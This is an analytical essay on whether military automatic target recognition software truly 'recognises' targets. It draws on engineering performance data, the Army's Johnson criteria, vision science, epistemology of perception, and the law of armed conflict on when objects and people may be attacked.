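# Whether automatic target recognition is recognition: pattern matching, new conditions and the meaning of machine confidence

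## Automatic target recognition and the objection to its name

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that locates objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to classes. A class can be as coarse as "tracked vehicle" or as fine as one model of tank. The data usually come from a thermal or television camera, laser radar, or synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground from a moving platform, by day or night and through cloud. Armed forces want ATR mostly because their sensors collect far more imagery than their analysts can examine.

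The dispute about ATR starts with its name. In ordinary speech, recognising something means knowing what it is. Critics say that ATR applies patterns from past data without knowing what it has detected, and that its output no longer has a sound basis once conditions differ from those in the data. Defenders use "recognition" to mean a performance that anyone can measure. Which side has the better case depends a good deal on what the software does between the sensor and the operator's screen.

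### From the sensor image to a named target

A radar image of countryside may cover many square kilometres and contain two tanks or none, so running an elaborate algorithm on every patch would waste most of the computation. Designers therefore build ATR as a pipeline, as Dudgeon and Lacoss explained in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (1993). Quick, crude tests run on all the data, and slower, more exact ones run only on the small part that remains.

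The first stage searches for candidates. In a SAR image, a common test compares each pixel's brightness with the average around it and flags the pixel if the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold changes with the local background, which keeps the false alarm rate roughly steady from meadow to forest. Vehicles pass this test because metal reflects radar strongly, but many other objects do too. A second stage therefore examines each flagged region and rejects clutter, meaning real objects that resemble targets but aren't, such as a bush, a shed or, in thermal images, a hot patch of ground. In the third stage, a classifier gives a small cut-out of each remaining region one score for each class on its list, and the class with the highest score becomes the answer. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this classical three-stage design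 to work published in 1993 by Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre.

The pipeline outputs a target report. Bruce Schachter's textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists its minimum contents as the object's position in the image and on the map, the classes assigned to it, and a probability estimate for each class. An operator may see this as a box and a label over the video, but the operator and the classifier don't necessarily receive the same data. In one of Schachter's examples, the software receives 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel while the person watches 30 frames a second at 8 bits, so someone who checks a result on the screen may be checking it against poorer data than the software used.

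Lowering any threshold in the pipeline makes the system miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms. Dougherty (2005), in *Report on Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, reported measurements for the SAR algorithms of that time on images with a resolution of 0.3 metres. When developers set the algorithms to detect 90% of targets, clutter caused about one false alarm per square kilometre. At a 50% detection rate, the figure fell to about one per 50 square kilometres. In the report's sample calculation, an aircraft searches 4,000 square kilometres an hour. The 90% setting would produce 4,000 false alarms an hour, more than one a second. The 50% setting would produce 80 but miss half the targets.

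Vehicles outside the class list were a harder problem than clutter. At the sensitive setting, the algorithms in Dougherty's report labelled half of the non-target objects as one of the target types they were trained on, and 90% of the non-target vehicles that were about the size of a target. These algorithms predate deep networks, so their error rates should not be applied to current ones. But any classifier that has a dozen labels to choose from and can't reliably reject an input will mislabel some vehicles, for example by labelling a lorry as a tank.

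### Aided and automatic recognition

The word "automatic" is used loosely in ATR. In the 1980s, a working group of industry and government engineers defined ATR to cover both systems that run without human intervention and systems with a person in the loop. Engineers call the second kind aided target recognition, in which the software proposes a result and a person confirms or rejects it. Schachter remarks that most ATR systems are aided in this broad sense.

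Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, described an Army trial in which a small drone launched, flew to an area, searched it and sent back detections with no further human input. Soldiers could then choose which detection to nominate for attack. The Army had not yet fielded the system at the time.

In the automatic case, the result goes straight to a weapon's guidance, but the degree of autonomy varies. A missile may use ATR only in its last seconds, to steer onto an object that a person has already chosen. In 2005 Dougherty's panel judged that use to be well within the state of the art, but considered ATR unready for weapons that release or select targets on their own. It reserved the word "targeting" for the human decision that designates an object as a target, and saw no direct role for ATR in that step. The reason for caution is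 that an analyst who catches a false alarm on a screen loses only a few seconds, while in a weapon nobody is there to catch it.

### Three generations of classifier

**Template matching** is the oldest approach. Engineers store example images of each target, taken from many angles, and the software compares a new image with all of them. One simple measure is the mean squared difference, which is calculated by subtracting the template from the image pixel by pixel, squaring the differences and averaging them. The software then labels the target with the name of the template that gives the smallest result. A variant replaces the images with short lists of measurements, such as length or texture, and compares those. Dougherty wrote in 2005 that templates were still the most common form of stored target knowledge. He added that the database has to cover each target in its various poses and configurations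 and against different backgrounds, and that performance depends directly on how complete it is. A tank's turret alone can point in any direction. A similar method went into service in the 1980s on the Tomahawk cruise missile, which matched camera images of the ground against stored scenes to correct its navigation.

**Model-based recognition** replaces the stored pictures with a description of the object, often a three-dimensional geometric model. The software forms a hypothesis from the image (this type of tank, at this angle and this range), uses the model to predict which features should appear and where, and compares the prediction with the data. If the match is poor, it tries another hypothesis. The features correspond to identifiable parts, such as the gun, the turret and the body, so a match can survive when a tree hides one of them. Dudgeon and Lacoss saw this as the attraction of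 the method, at least in principle. The difficulties they listed included building the models, which analysts often did by hand, and the need to start from a short list of hypotheses that contains the right one.

**Deep networks** use neither the hand-made description nor the hand-picked measurements. They pass the image through many layers of simple computations with adjustable parameters. In training, an algorithm changes the parameters step by step so that the network's answers better match the labels on thousands of example images. The network learns its own features in this way and need not contain an explicit model of a turret. Dudgeon and Lacoss wrote in 1993 that the performance of neural networks, then at an early stage, on new data depends on how well people have labelled the training data and how representative those data are. In the 2010s deep networks became the dominant method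 in SAR recognition. Since about 2020, according to Zhou and colleagues, researchers have been putting knowledge of radar physics back into them, partly because networks that learn from data alone generalise poorly to changed conditions.

Much of the evidence for this progress comes from one benchmark, MSTAR. It is a public set of 14,557 SAR images of ten military vehicle types, which a US research programme collected in the mid-1990s. Each image is a small cut-out of a single vehicle at a resolution of 0.3 metres. Deep networks now classify close to 99% of the standard test images correctly, and Zhou and colleagues describe evaluation on the set as approaching saturation. But in this test someone has already detected the vehicles and removed the clutter, and every vehicle is one of the ten listed types. The score therefore measures the last stage of the pipeline under those conditions, not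 performance in a search over open country.

### Where such systems are in use in 2026

The largest American example is Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. ATR is one of its many data feeds. CSIS, a Washington research institute, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that computer-vision models find and label possible targets in drone or satellite imagery and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. The user reviews the label and can then compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, order a strike and watch its effect. More than 100,000 people use the platform, up from about 50,000 in January 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the platform had been extended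 to every Marine Corps command.

Harper quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure measures the pace of the whole platform, from data to weapon, not how often Maven's recognition software labeled objects correctly.

In Ukraine, recognition more often runs on the weapon itself, because jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot. A Ukrainian pilot told Martyshchenko (2026), in Radio Svoboda's *Found it, hit it. Without the operator now*, that the software can draw a box around a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not even see it. *Russia's autonomous long-range weapons* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) describes Russian drones and missiles that lock onto targets automatically and keep guiding after they lose contact with the operator.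 *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code in one wreck.

### Murray's claim and the reply

On 29 July 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, compared ATR with the Army's qualification of tank gunners, who have to name vehicles on flash cards. He was speaking on the public radio programme *On Point*, in a broadcast that NPR Illinois lists as *Understanding The AI Warfare And Its Implications* (2021). He said he couldn't "imagine an automated target recognition system not doing a better job" than human memory. If a soldier needed 90% on the cards to sit in the gunner's seat, Murray expected an algorithm with the right training data to score higher. The gunner would then decide whether the algorithm was right, and pull the trigger.

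The 90% figure was an illustration, and Murray put the pass mark at 80% in another interview, in Warrior Maven's *Warfare commander says AI will dominate future hyperactive battlefield*. With either figure, his claim is that the Army already trusts people who pass a test and that a machine can pass it by a wider margin. He was also describing an aided system, in which a person makes the final decision.

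Edgar Jatho, a US Navy commander, and the computer scientist Joshua Kroll replied in February 2022 with *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?*, a prize-winning essay in the US Naval Institute's magazine. They used Murray's tank as their running example and saw in his remark "a failure of imagination" about the limits of the technology. They also cited Scarlet Dragon, an Army exercise of October 2021 in which F-35 aircraft were to drop two live bombs on range targets that an AI tool had selected. Defense One reported in *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021) that the exercise applied software from Project Maven to satellite images, with thousands of potential targets across some 7,200 square kilometres.

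Their central charge is that an automated classifier "does far less than the term 'recognition' implies". The argument behind it runs as follows.

1. When a person recognises something in a targeting task, this includes discerning why a part of the scene might be a target, as well as identifying the object.
2. People understand concepts. They can generalise beyond the situation in front of them, loosely gauge how uncertain they are, and interpret new scenes with little confusion.
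3. A classifier applies patterns, which programmers wrote or which an analysis of data extracted. It cannot understand the reasons for selecting a target, and it cannot generalise beyond those patterns.
4. In a situation that has never come up before, perhaps no known pattern applies. The system still produces an answer, which is then "knowledgeless, baseless guidance".

Jatho and Kroll conclude that using the word "recognition" tacitly treats an algorithm as a person, and so misleads people about what they are buying. They also conclude that humans and machines need separate measures because they perform different tasks in different ways, so a gunner's 90% cannot be meaningfully compared with an algorithm's 95%.

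It is possible to accept either conclusion without the other. Someone could accept the word "recognition", as most engineers do, and still hold that a flash-card score predicts a gunner's performance in battle much better than it predicts a machine's. On this argument, the cards test part of a wider ability that the person had before the test and uses outside it, while the classifier may have little ability beyond what the score measures. Someone else could think the word a bad choice and still consider the scores a fair basis for deciding whether the gunner or the machine should name the vehicle.

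The premises also need different kinds of support. What recognition includes in targeting is partly a question about words and military tasks, which no accuracy test can settle. Experiments can test whether people generalise better than classifiers and how well people gauge their own uncertainty. The comparisons of people and machines that Jatho and Kroll cite used classifiers of everyday photographs, and their essay gives no measured results from a military ATR system.

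They see an urgent need for the Navy to move forward with the technology, and they expect well-designed teams of people and machines to outperform either alone. They also allow that Murray may be right about the cards, since image-recognition models may well beat people on simple tests of that kind, but they deny that this shows much about selecting targets.

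## Recognition as a military grade, a human ability and a kind of knowledge

Jatho and Kroll and the engineers they criticise may mean different things by "recognition". An Army engineer means a level of detail at which an observer can say that a vehicle is a tank and not a truck. A vision scientist means the ability, shared by people and many animals, to tell what an object is despite changes in how it looks. Philosophers, like most people in everyday talk, treat recognising a tank as one way of coming to know that a tank is there. An ATR system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

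### The Army's scale

The military meaning goes back to John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night-vision laboratory. In 1958 he wanted to predict how far away an observer could make out a target through a viewing device. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) describes his procedure. Johnson showed observers military targets and increased the range until they could only just detect a target, name its type or name its model. He then placed a pattern of dark and light bars at the same range and made the bars narrower until the observers could only just separate them. One dark bar and one light bar make a line pair. Johnson measured the detail each task required, regardless of the device, by counting how many of these finest visible line pairs fit across the target's smallest dimension.

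Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, list his results:

| Task | What the observer can tell | Line pairs for 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | An object of military significance is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 |
| Orientation | Which way the object is pointing | 1.4 ± 0.35 |
| Recognition | Its type (tank, truck, jeep) | 4.0 ± 0.8 |
| Identification | Its model (an M-48 tank) | 6.4 ± 1.5 |

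For a tank 2.4 metres high, recognition at this level requires a device that can separate line pairs 60 centimetres wide. Identification requires one that can separate line pairs about 38 centimetres wide.

The 50% is a reference point, not a pass mark. Army modellers later added a formula for other success rates. If N is the number of line pairs the observer has and N50 is the number needed for 50% success, the probability of success is

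P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N50).

With seven line pairs across a tank, N/N50 is 1.75 for recognition, which gives an observer a probability P of about 90% of recognizing the target as a tank. At the same distance, the probability of identifying the model is about 58%.

The figures and the names of the levels vary. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, credit Johnson with eight line pairs for identification, not 6.4. The ACQUIRE model, which the Army adopted in the 1990s, put recognition at 3.0, partly because it accounted for both the height and the width of the target. It also had a "classification" level, which in Army use means telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition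 tasks*, adds "fingerprinting" at the top of the scale, for picking out the one vehicle whose occupants planted a bomb. *Definitions and Performance Measures* advises each programme to define the terms for itself. One programme counted a person on foot as "identified" once the system had established that he was carrying a large weapon and not a farm tool or a length of timber, whereas at the gate of a military base the word could mean finding out his name.

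Ratches and colleagues define the probability of recognition as the probability of correctly determining a target's class, which any process could do, whether or not it involves thought. They report that in government tests of early-1980s ATR systems, recognition was little better than random guessing. A current classifier that correctly names the vehicle types in MSTAR is performing identification, one level above recognition, although it only has to choose among ten types.

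Ratches and colleagues note, however, that the definitions were "developed for the human operator" before engineers applied them to machines. The task of telling a tank from a truck transfers easily to a machine, but the line-pair figures don't, because they measure how much detail a human eye and brain need, and a classifier may need more or less.

Human performance isn't a very consistent standard either. In a 1983 experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, observers needed 0.5 line pairs for 50% detection in scenes with little clutter and 2.5 in scenes with a lot. Some observers consistently did better than others, a difference that most of the models leave out. The target matters even more. In studies by Leachtenauer and colleagues, observers needed from 3 to 44 lines (1.5 to 22 line pairs) to identify different military aircraft from above. He concluded that overall size is a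 poor guide, and that an observer has to see the features that distinguish an object from the others it might be.

A human score therefore depends on the list of alternatives, much as a classifier's does. Leachtenauer describes an experiment in which 15 observers identified televised pictures of six fighter aircraft. Confusions between the A-4 and the F-4, which both have engine intakes above the wing, made up 44% of the errors when the aircraft were seen from the front but only 8% from the side. Had the A-4 not been among the six, the same observers would presumably have scored higher on F-4s.

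### What vision scientists ask of recognition

A person can name a car from the front or the side, at dusk, or with half of it behind a hedge. Pixel by pixel, these images have little in common, and the front view of a van may be closer to the front view of the car than the car's side view is. Vision scientists treat tolerance of this variation as the central problem of object recognition. Someone who can name a car in only one photograph has remembered that photograph and may have learned nothing about cars.

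DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, treat recognition as something close to fast classification. They study "core object recognition", the ability to tell an object from others after seeing an image for less than 200 milliseconds, with no warning of what will appear or where, and despite changes in position, size, pose and background. On their account, the brain does this largely in one forward pass from the eye through a series of areas in the visual cortex, each of which recombines the signals it receives from the one before. In the early areas, the activity patterns for cars and for other objects are so entangled that no simple rule separates them. In the inferior temporal cortex, at the end of the series, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity is enough to separate them.

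That description nearly fits a deep network, whose last layer also computes weighted sums. If the account is right, a classifier and a person in the first fifth of a second do broadly the same kind of thing, and the interesting comparison is how much variation each can tolerate. But a single forward sweep may be too simple an explanation even for quick glimpses. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) tested monkeys on images that the animals recognized well but deep networks got wrong. In the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the activity that encoded the answer appeared about 30 milliseconds later, on average, than for images the networks could also handle. The delay suggests that recognizing the harder images depends on signals passing back and forth between brain areas.

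Neurologists have a different reason for requiring more of recognition. *Associative Visual Agnosia* (Rubens and Benson, 1971) describes a physician with brain damage who could copy drawings accurately but could not say what he had drawn. Shown a stethoscope, he described a long cord with a round thing at the end and asked whether it might be a watch. He could see the shape, but it no longer brought back what he knew about the object. Researchers dispute how normal such patients' vision is, since many copy slowly, line by line. In another condition, optic aphasia, patients cannot name an object they see but can mime how to use it. Most people would say these patients recognise the object and have lost only the ability to name it by sight.

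These cases support the view that recognition means connecting what one sees with what one already knows. Naming is then a common sign of recognition, but a person can recognise an object without being able to name it. Naming without recognition should also be possible, and a standard ATR classifier looks like an example. It answers "T-72" because that label has the highest of ten scores, and nothing in the classifier connects the label with a crew, the range of a gun or the fact that tanks rarely travel alone. A designer can link the label to a database and show the gun's range on the screen, but the operator still has to work out what that range means for the scene. A vision-language model, which has learned from text as well as images, contains some of these connections, so the point applies mainly to classifiers with a fixed list of labels.

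ATR fits DiCarlo and colleagues' narrower definition better. A classifier that stays accurate when the pose, lighting and background change has a limited version of the ability, for the objects on its list. A template matcher has less of a claim to it, because it relies on an engineer to store another picture for a new angle.

### Being right and knowing it

"Recognise" is also a verb of success. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated verbs for trying to do something, such as "treat" and "hunt", from verbs that report success, such as "cure" and "find". He pointed out that a runner doesn't win just by running, because the others also have to reach the tape after him. Doctors cannot cure unsuccessfully, but only because a failed treatment isn't called a cure, not because doctors are infallible. In the same way, a gunner who mistakes a bus for a tank has not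 recognised a tank, however sure he was.

Recognition therefore depends partly on what is in the field. The same computation on the same pixels can be recognition if the object is a tank and a mistake if it is a good copy. The name "automatic target recognition" thus describes what the software does when it is correct. Engineers also have a more careful verb. In *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a classifier "declares" an object to be a T-72, and testers then count how many declarations were correct.

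A correct declaration might still be luck, and most philosophers would not call a lucky guess knowledge. Alvin Goldman's paper *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) describes a subtler kind of luck. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn clearly and says, "That's a barn." He is right, but he doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Had one of them stood in the same place, he would have called it a barn too. Goldman concluded that Henry doesn't know it is a barn, because to know by looking, a person must be able to tell the real thing from the alternatives that are relevant where he is.

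Suppose an army parks one real tank and nine inflatable ones along the edge of a wood, and all ten look alike through a daylight camera at two kilometres. A gunner who hasn't heard about the decoys looks at the real one and says "tank". He is right, but on Goldman's analysis he doesn't know it, because he would have said the same about the other nine. The same problem applies to a classifier that uses the same camera and labels all ten as tanks. A confidence score of 0.99 for the real tank doesn't distinguish it from the decoys if each of them also gets 0.99.

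A person or a machine therefore meets Goldman's condition if they can tell a tank from the fakes that are actually around. A classifier with a thermal camera may meet it by picking out the one vehicle with a warm engine, while the gunner using a daylight sight fails. If the decoy makers add heaters, both fail.

The gunner's one advantage is that he can respond to a warning about the decoys by becoming less sure, looking for track marks in the mud or asking for a second sensor. The classifier's score for a given image stays the same unless someone changes the system. The settings of an ATR system may include an assumption about how common real targets are, but a person has to hear about the decoys and update it.

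The ATR equivalent of a fake barn is a "confuser", an object that resembles a target. Testers deliberately include confusers in an experiment and record the share that the system rejects. They can only use look-alikes they have thought of, and Goldman left open exactly which fakes are relevant. If the nearest decoys are in a depot a thousand kilometres away, most people would probably say that the gunner knows what he is looking at. If the enemy moves them to the front overnight, he no longer knows, though his eyesight and training have not changed. A classifier's test report would not change either, but the classifier's correct answers in that sector would now be partly luck.

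Not everyone accepts Goldman's verdict. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter, Stich and Machery (2014) put cases of this kind to members of the public. Participants attributed knowledge less readily than in ordinary cases, but on the whole they still attributed it, and adding more fakes didn't change this. The result weakens the claim that the gunner "doesn't know" in the everyday sense of the word. His next call is still no safer, because if he labels all ten vehicles as tanks, he will be wrong nine times.

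Whether a classifier can know anything is a separate question. Goldman was analysing the knowledge of people, who have beliefs. David Armstrong compared simple perceptual knowledge with the reading of a reliable thermometer, which can track the temperature without believing anything. Similarly, a classifier that separates tanks from the local decoys would be a good indicator of tanks, and an operator who had grounds to trust it could come to know from its output that a tank was there. Anyone who thinks knowledge requires belief will attribute that knowledge to the operator rather than the classifier.

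### McDermott's warning and the engineers' reply

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) attacked his colleagues' habit of naming programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the central passage, in which he argues that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent" and may mislead many people, especially himself. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You* discusses another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, which leaves very little to admire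 once STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073.

ATR loses less than that when it is renamed. A contractor could tell buyers that G0034 takes a small cut-out of a radar image and returns ten scores, and that the highest score belonged to the right vehicle in 99% of the test images. The system would still be worth paying for. But a buyer who had heard only the new name would probably ask what the test images looked like and what G0034 does with an eleventh vehicle, and the word "recognition" makes those questions easier to forget. McDermott's "until proven innocent" demands proof, and a published test result can provide some of it.

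Engineers can reply that words lose their psychological meaning after long technical use. Computer "memory" no longer suggests human remembering, and "computer" itself once meant a person who did calculations. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a review of AI systems that keep records of their own processing, gives this reply some support. It notes that labels borrowed from human cognition may have precise, even technical, definitions. One system it covers, Meta-AQUA, labels its steps with terms such as "Memory Retrieval" and "Infer". "Recognition" has a stronger claim to a technical meaning than most such labels, because the Army wrote down its definition decades ago.

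Mitchell argues that calling such terms shorthand is not an adequate defence, because shorthand can mislead the public and the press and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. She extends McDermott's warning to the names of tests. A program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark and still fall far short of their general ability to read. By the same reasoning, "probability of recognition" could be a wishful name.

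Some evidence supports her view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on human-like descriptions of AI, concludes that the problem extends to technical jargon. It cites Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that talk of a model's "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate AI systems, and Ibrahim and Cheng, who found a rise in anthropomorphic sentences in computer science abstracts. But this research is mainly about language models, and a count of sentences doesn't show what readers concluded from them. A more direct test for ATR would give two groups of officers the same specifications, headed "target recognition" for one group and "target classification" for the other, and ask both how well the system would perform in an unfamiliar theatre.

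The history of the Army's term also weakens the engineers' reply. "Recognition" became a technical term as a grade for soldiers looking through a sight, not by being used for machines until its human meaning wore off. Johnson did not need to include tolerance of new viewpoints, or a basic idea of what a tank is, in his definition, because every observer he tested already had both. When a machine replaces the observer, the same definition no longer guarantees either. The technical meaning is adequate in a test report that states the classes and the conditions. It is less safe in a comparison like General Murray's, which sets a gunner's percentage beside an algorithm's, because the listener makes assumptions about what the percentage leaves out.

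### A mine, a pigeon, a recruit and a radar classifier

A typical anti-tank mine goes off under a load heavier than a person, often 150 kilograms or more. This separates tanks from people on foot, but a bus also sets the mine off, so it can't tell a tank from a truck and doesn't reach the Army's recognition grade. Hardly anyone would say that the mine recognised a tank it destroyed, and Goldman's condition suggests that this is because it would have gone off under a bus as well. Hitting the right target is therefore weak evidence of recognition. Other mines are more selective. The American CAPTOR naval mine detected submarines by sound and filtered out surface ships, which is at least a form of classification.

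Pigeons come much closer. During the Second World War the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained them to guide a glide bomb by pecking at the image of its target on a screen, although the armed forces never used the system. Herrnstein and Loveland (1964), in *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon*, trained pigeons to peck when a photograph contained a person. The birds succeeded with widely varied pictures, including new ones. A pigeon that did the same with tanks and trucks would earn the Army's grade, and its tolerance of new views would give it much of what core object recognition requires. It would presumably know only that pecking at tanks brings food. The test would have to use new pictures, because a high score on familiar ones may show only a good memory for pictures. Vaughan and Greene (1984), in *Pigeon Visual Memory Capacity*, found that pigeons could learn by rote which of 320 photographs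 belonged to each of two arbitrary groups.

The same doubt applies to a recruit who has memorised his flash cards. If he has learned that the card with the bent corner is the T-72, he can score above 90% and have no skill he can use in the field. Unlike the pigeon, though, he knew before he saw the cards that tanks have crews and engines and that armies build fakes. If an instructor tells him in one sentence that the enemy has put T-72 barrels on another vehicle, he can use the information the same afternoon. By the neurologists' standard, he recognises tanks in general even though he is bad at telling models apart, which is the only skill the card score measures.

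A radar classifier trained on MSTAR has roughly the opposite profile. It is very good at telling vehicle models apart but has no general concept of a tank to fall back on. On the Army's scale, it identifies vehicles if they are among the types it was trained on. It has even the narrow ability that DiCarlo and colleagues describe only if it stays accurate when angles, terrain and radar settings differ from those in its training images. Whether its correct answers meet Goldman's condition depends on which other vehicles are in the area. At their sensitive setting, the older SAR algorithms in Dougherty's report mislabelled most other vehicles of about a target's size. In an area with many such vehicles, an algorithm that correctly labelled a tank would have been right by luck, as Henry was about his barn.

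## Recognising an object and judging that it may be attacked

A gunner who correctly identifies a vehicle as a T-72 has not yet given a reason why it may be attacked. In the first premise of their argument, Jatho and Kroll count that reason as part of human recognition in a targeting task, and they distinguish image recognition from "the extended task of target recognition". The premise combines an object's class, which is the kind of thing it is (such as a lorry, a person or a building), with its status, which is whether the law allows an attack on it at that moment. A lorry stays a lorry until someone scraps it, but its status can change several times in a day.

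### What the law asks about an object

The standard definition of a lawful target comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The United States and Iran have signed the Protocol without ratifying it, but the US military's law of war manual uses much the same definition.

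| Ground | Meaning | Can an image show it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nature | The object is military in itself, like a tank or a howitzer | Usually |
| Location | An ordinary object or place matters because of where it is, like a bridge on a supply route | The position, yes; its importance depends on both sides' plans |
| Use | What the object is doing now, like a hotel that houses a headquarters | Sometimes, from aerials, guards or parked vehicles |
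| Purpose | What someone intends to do with it later, like a ferry due to carry troops next week | Hardly ever |

Most objects on ATR class lists are military by nature, and these are the objects for which an image helps most. Even they can fail the second condition. A tank on a plinth outside a museum may be a perfect example of a T-72, but destroying it would offer no military advantage.

Recognising a canvas-covered civilian lorry does almost nothing to establish whether it may be attacked. Suppose a classifier correctly labels the same vehicle "lorry" on three consecutive days, each time with a score of 0.97. On Monday it is carrying shells to a gun battery. Its use contributes to military action and its loss would keep shells from the guns, so it is a military objective. On Tuesday it is taking refugees away from the front, so it is a civilian object full of civilians. On Wednesday it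 stands abandoned at the roadside and contributes nothing to either side, although its location could make it a military objective again if it blocks the only road that an armoured column needs.

An army lorry would be a military objective by nature, even with refugees on board. The attacker would have to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage, under the separate rule of proportionality. To do that, the attacker needs to know roughly how many people are under the canvas.

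Sensors can supply some of the missing facts. A drone that has followed the lorry from an ammunition depot provides good evidence of its use, and a thermal camera can show on Wednesday that the engine is cold. The rest may come from an intercepted call or a soldier at a checkpoint. But a gunner who has only the single picture can't judge any better than the classifier, because neither can see what is under the canvas. Premise 1 therefore describes the gunner's job fairly but overstates what he can see. He finds the reason by combining the picture with what he has heard, read and watched.

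### People, and cases of doubt

A detector that labels someone "person with rifle" leaves even more unanswered about whether that person may be attacked. Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is in enemy hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too badly wounded or ill to defend himself, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A soldier can gain this protection within seconds, without moving or changing uniform. Developers could train a classifier to recognise raised hands and white flags. A man lying still in a ditch is harder to classify because he may be wounded, asleep or taking aim, and only the wound would protect him.

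Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, an attacker must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. In its 2015 manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but in a 2023 revision it told commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective.

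These rules concern doubt about status, which a class score doesn't measure. An operator can be 97% sure that an object is a lorry without knowing whether it is carrying shells.

### The critics' case and the reply

The roboticist Noel Sharkey based much of his case against autonomous weapons on this gap. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argued that robots lacked the sensing to tell civilians from combatants, and that even with better sensing, programmers would need a definition of "civilian" that they could turn into code. The Protocol defines civilians only negatively, as people who are not combatants, and applying that definition takes common sense and a grasp of the situation. One of Sharkey's examples is children whom fighters have forced to carry empty rifles. Software now detects people and weapons far better than it did in 2012, so his argument about definitions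 has held up better than his argument about sensing.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related objection to Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind Maven Smart System. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), she argued that when militaries claim accuracy, they confuse how precisely a weapon hits its designated target with whether anyone had good grounds for designating it.

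Defenders of ATR can accept nearly all of this and still reply that the machine need only name the class, because people supply the reason to attack. In General Murray's tank, the gunner supplies it after the software has named the vehicle. For a weapon that acts alone, a commander supplies it beforehand by setting an area, a period and a list of targets. If he knows that every tank in a valley belongs to the enemy, he can order a drone to attack any tank it finds there in the next hour, because the class is very good evidence of the status in that place and time.

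Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had chosen a target and bombed it successfully in a recent test, but had relied on a map drawn by a person. The drone "picked its own target" only in a narrow sense, because a person had settled part of the question in advance and the software chose within those limits.

The strength of the reply depends on how closely class and status go together inside the limits. It works well for tanks in an empty desert and badly for lorries. Suppose 100 lorries use a road one night, 90 of them carrying army supplies, and a commander permits attacks on any lorry there. Even with a flawless lorry detector, about one attack in ten would be on a civilian lorry. Reducing that figure would require better information about the lorries' loads or a narrower permission, because the detector already recognises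 every lorry correctly.

The commander's reason for permitting an attack can also stop applying while the permission is still in force. If a tank's crew climbs out with raised hands after 40 minutes, they have gained protection, although the tank looks the same. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. If the link is jammed, nobody can stop the attack, so the duty has no practical effect unless the software can detect the change itself.

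US policy leaves some room for interpretation. Oliverio (2026) explains in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that a 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that an approval button alone doesn't demonstrate control, because the person pressing it may lack the information or time to challenge a recommendation. Her objection also applies to the defenders' reply, because a person who approves a label without knowing what the vehicle is doing has given no reason to attack it.

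People also give wrong reasons for judging that something may be attacked. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American analysts had followed a white Toyota around Kabul for hours and believed that its driver, an aid worker, was loading explosives, when he was actually loading water containers. They correctly recognised a car and several men but misjudged what the men were doing.

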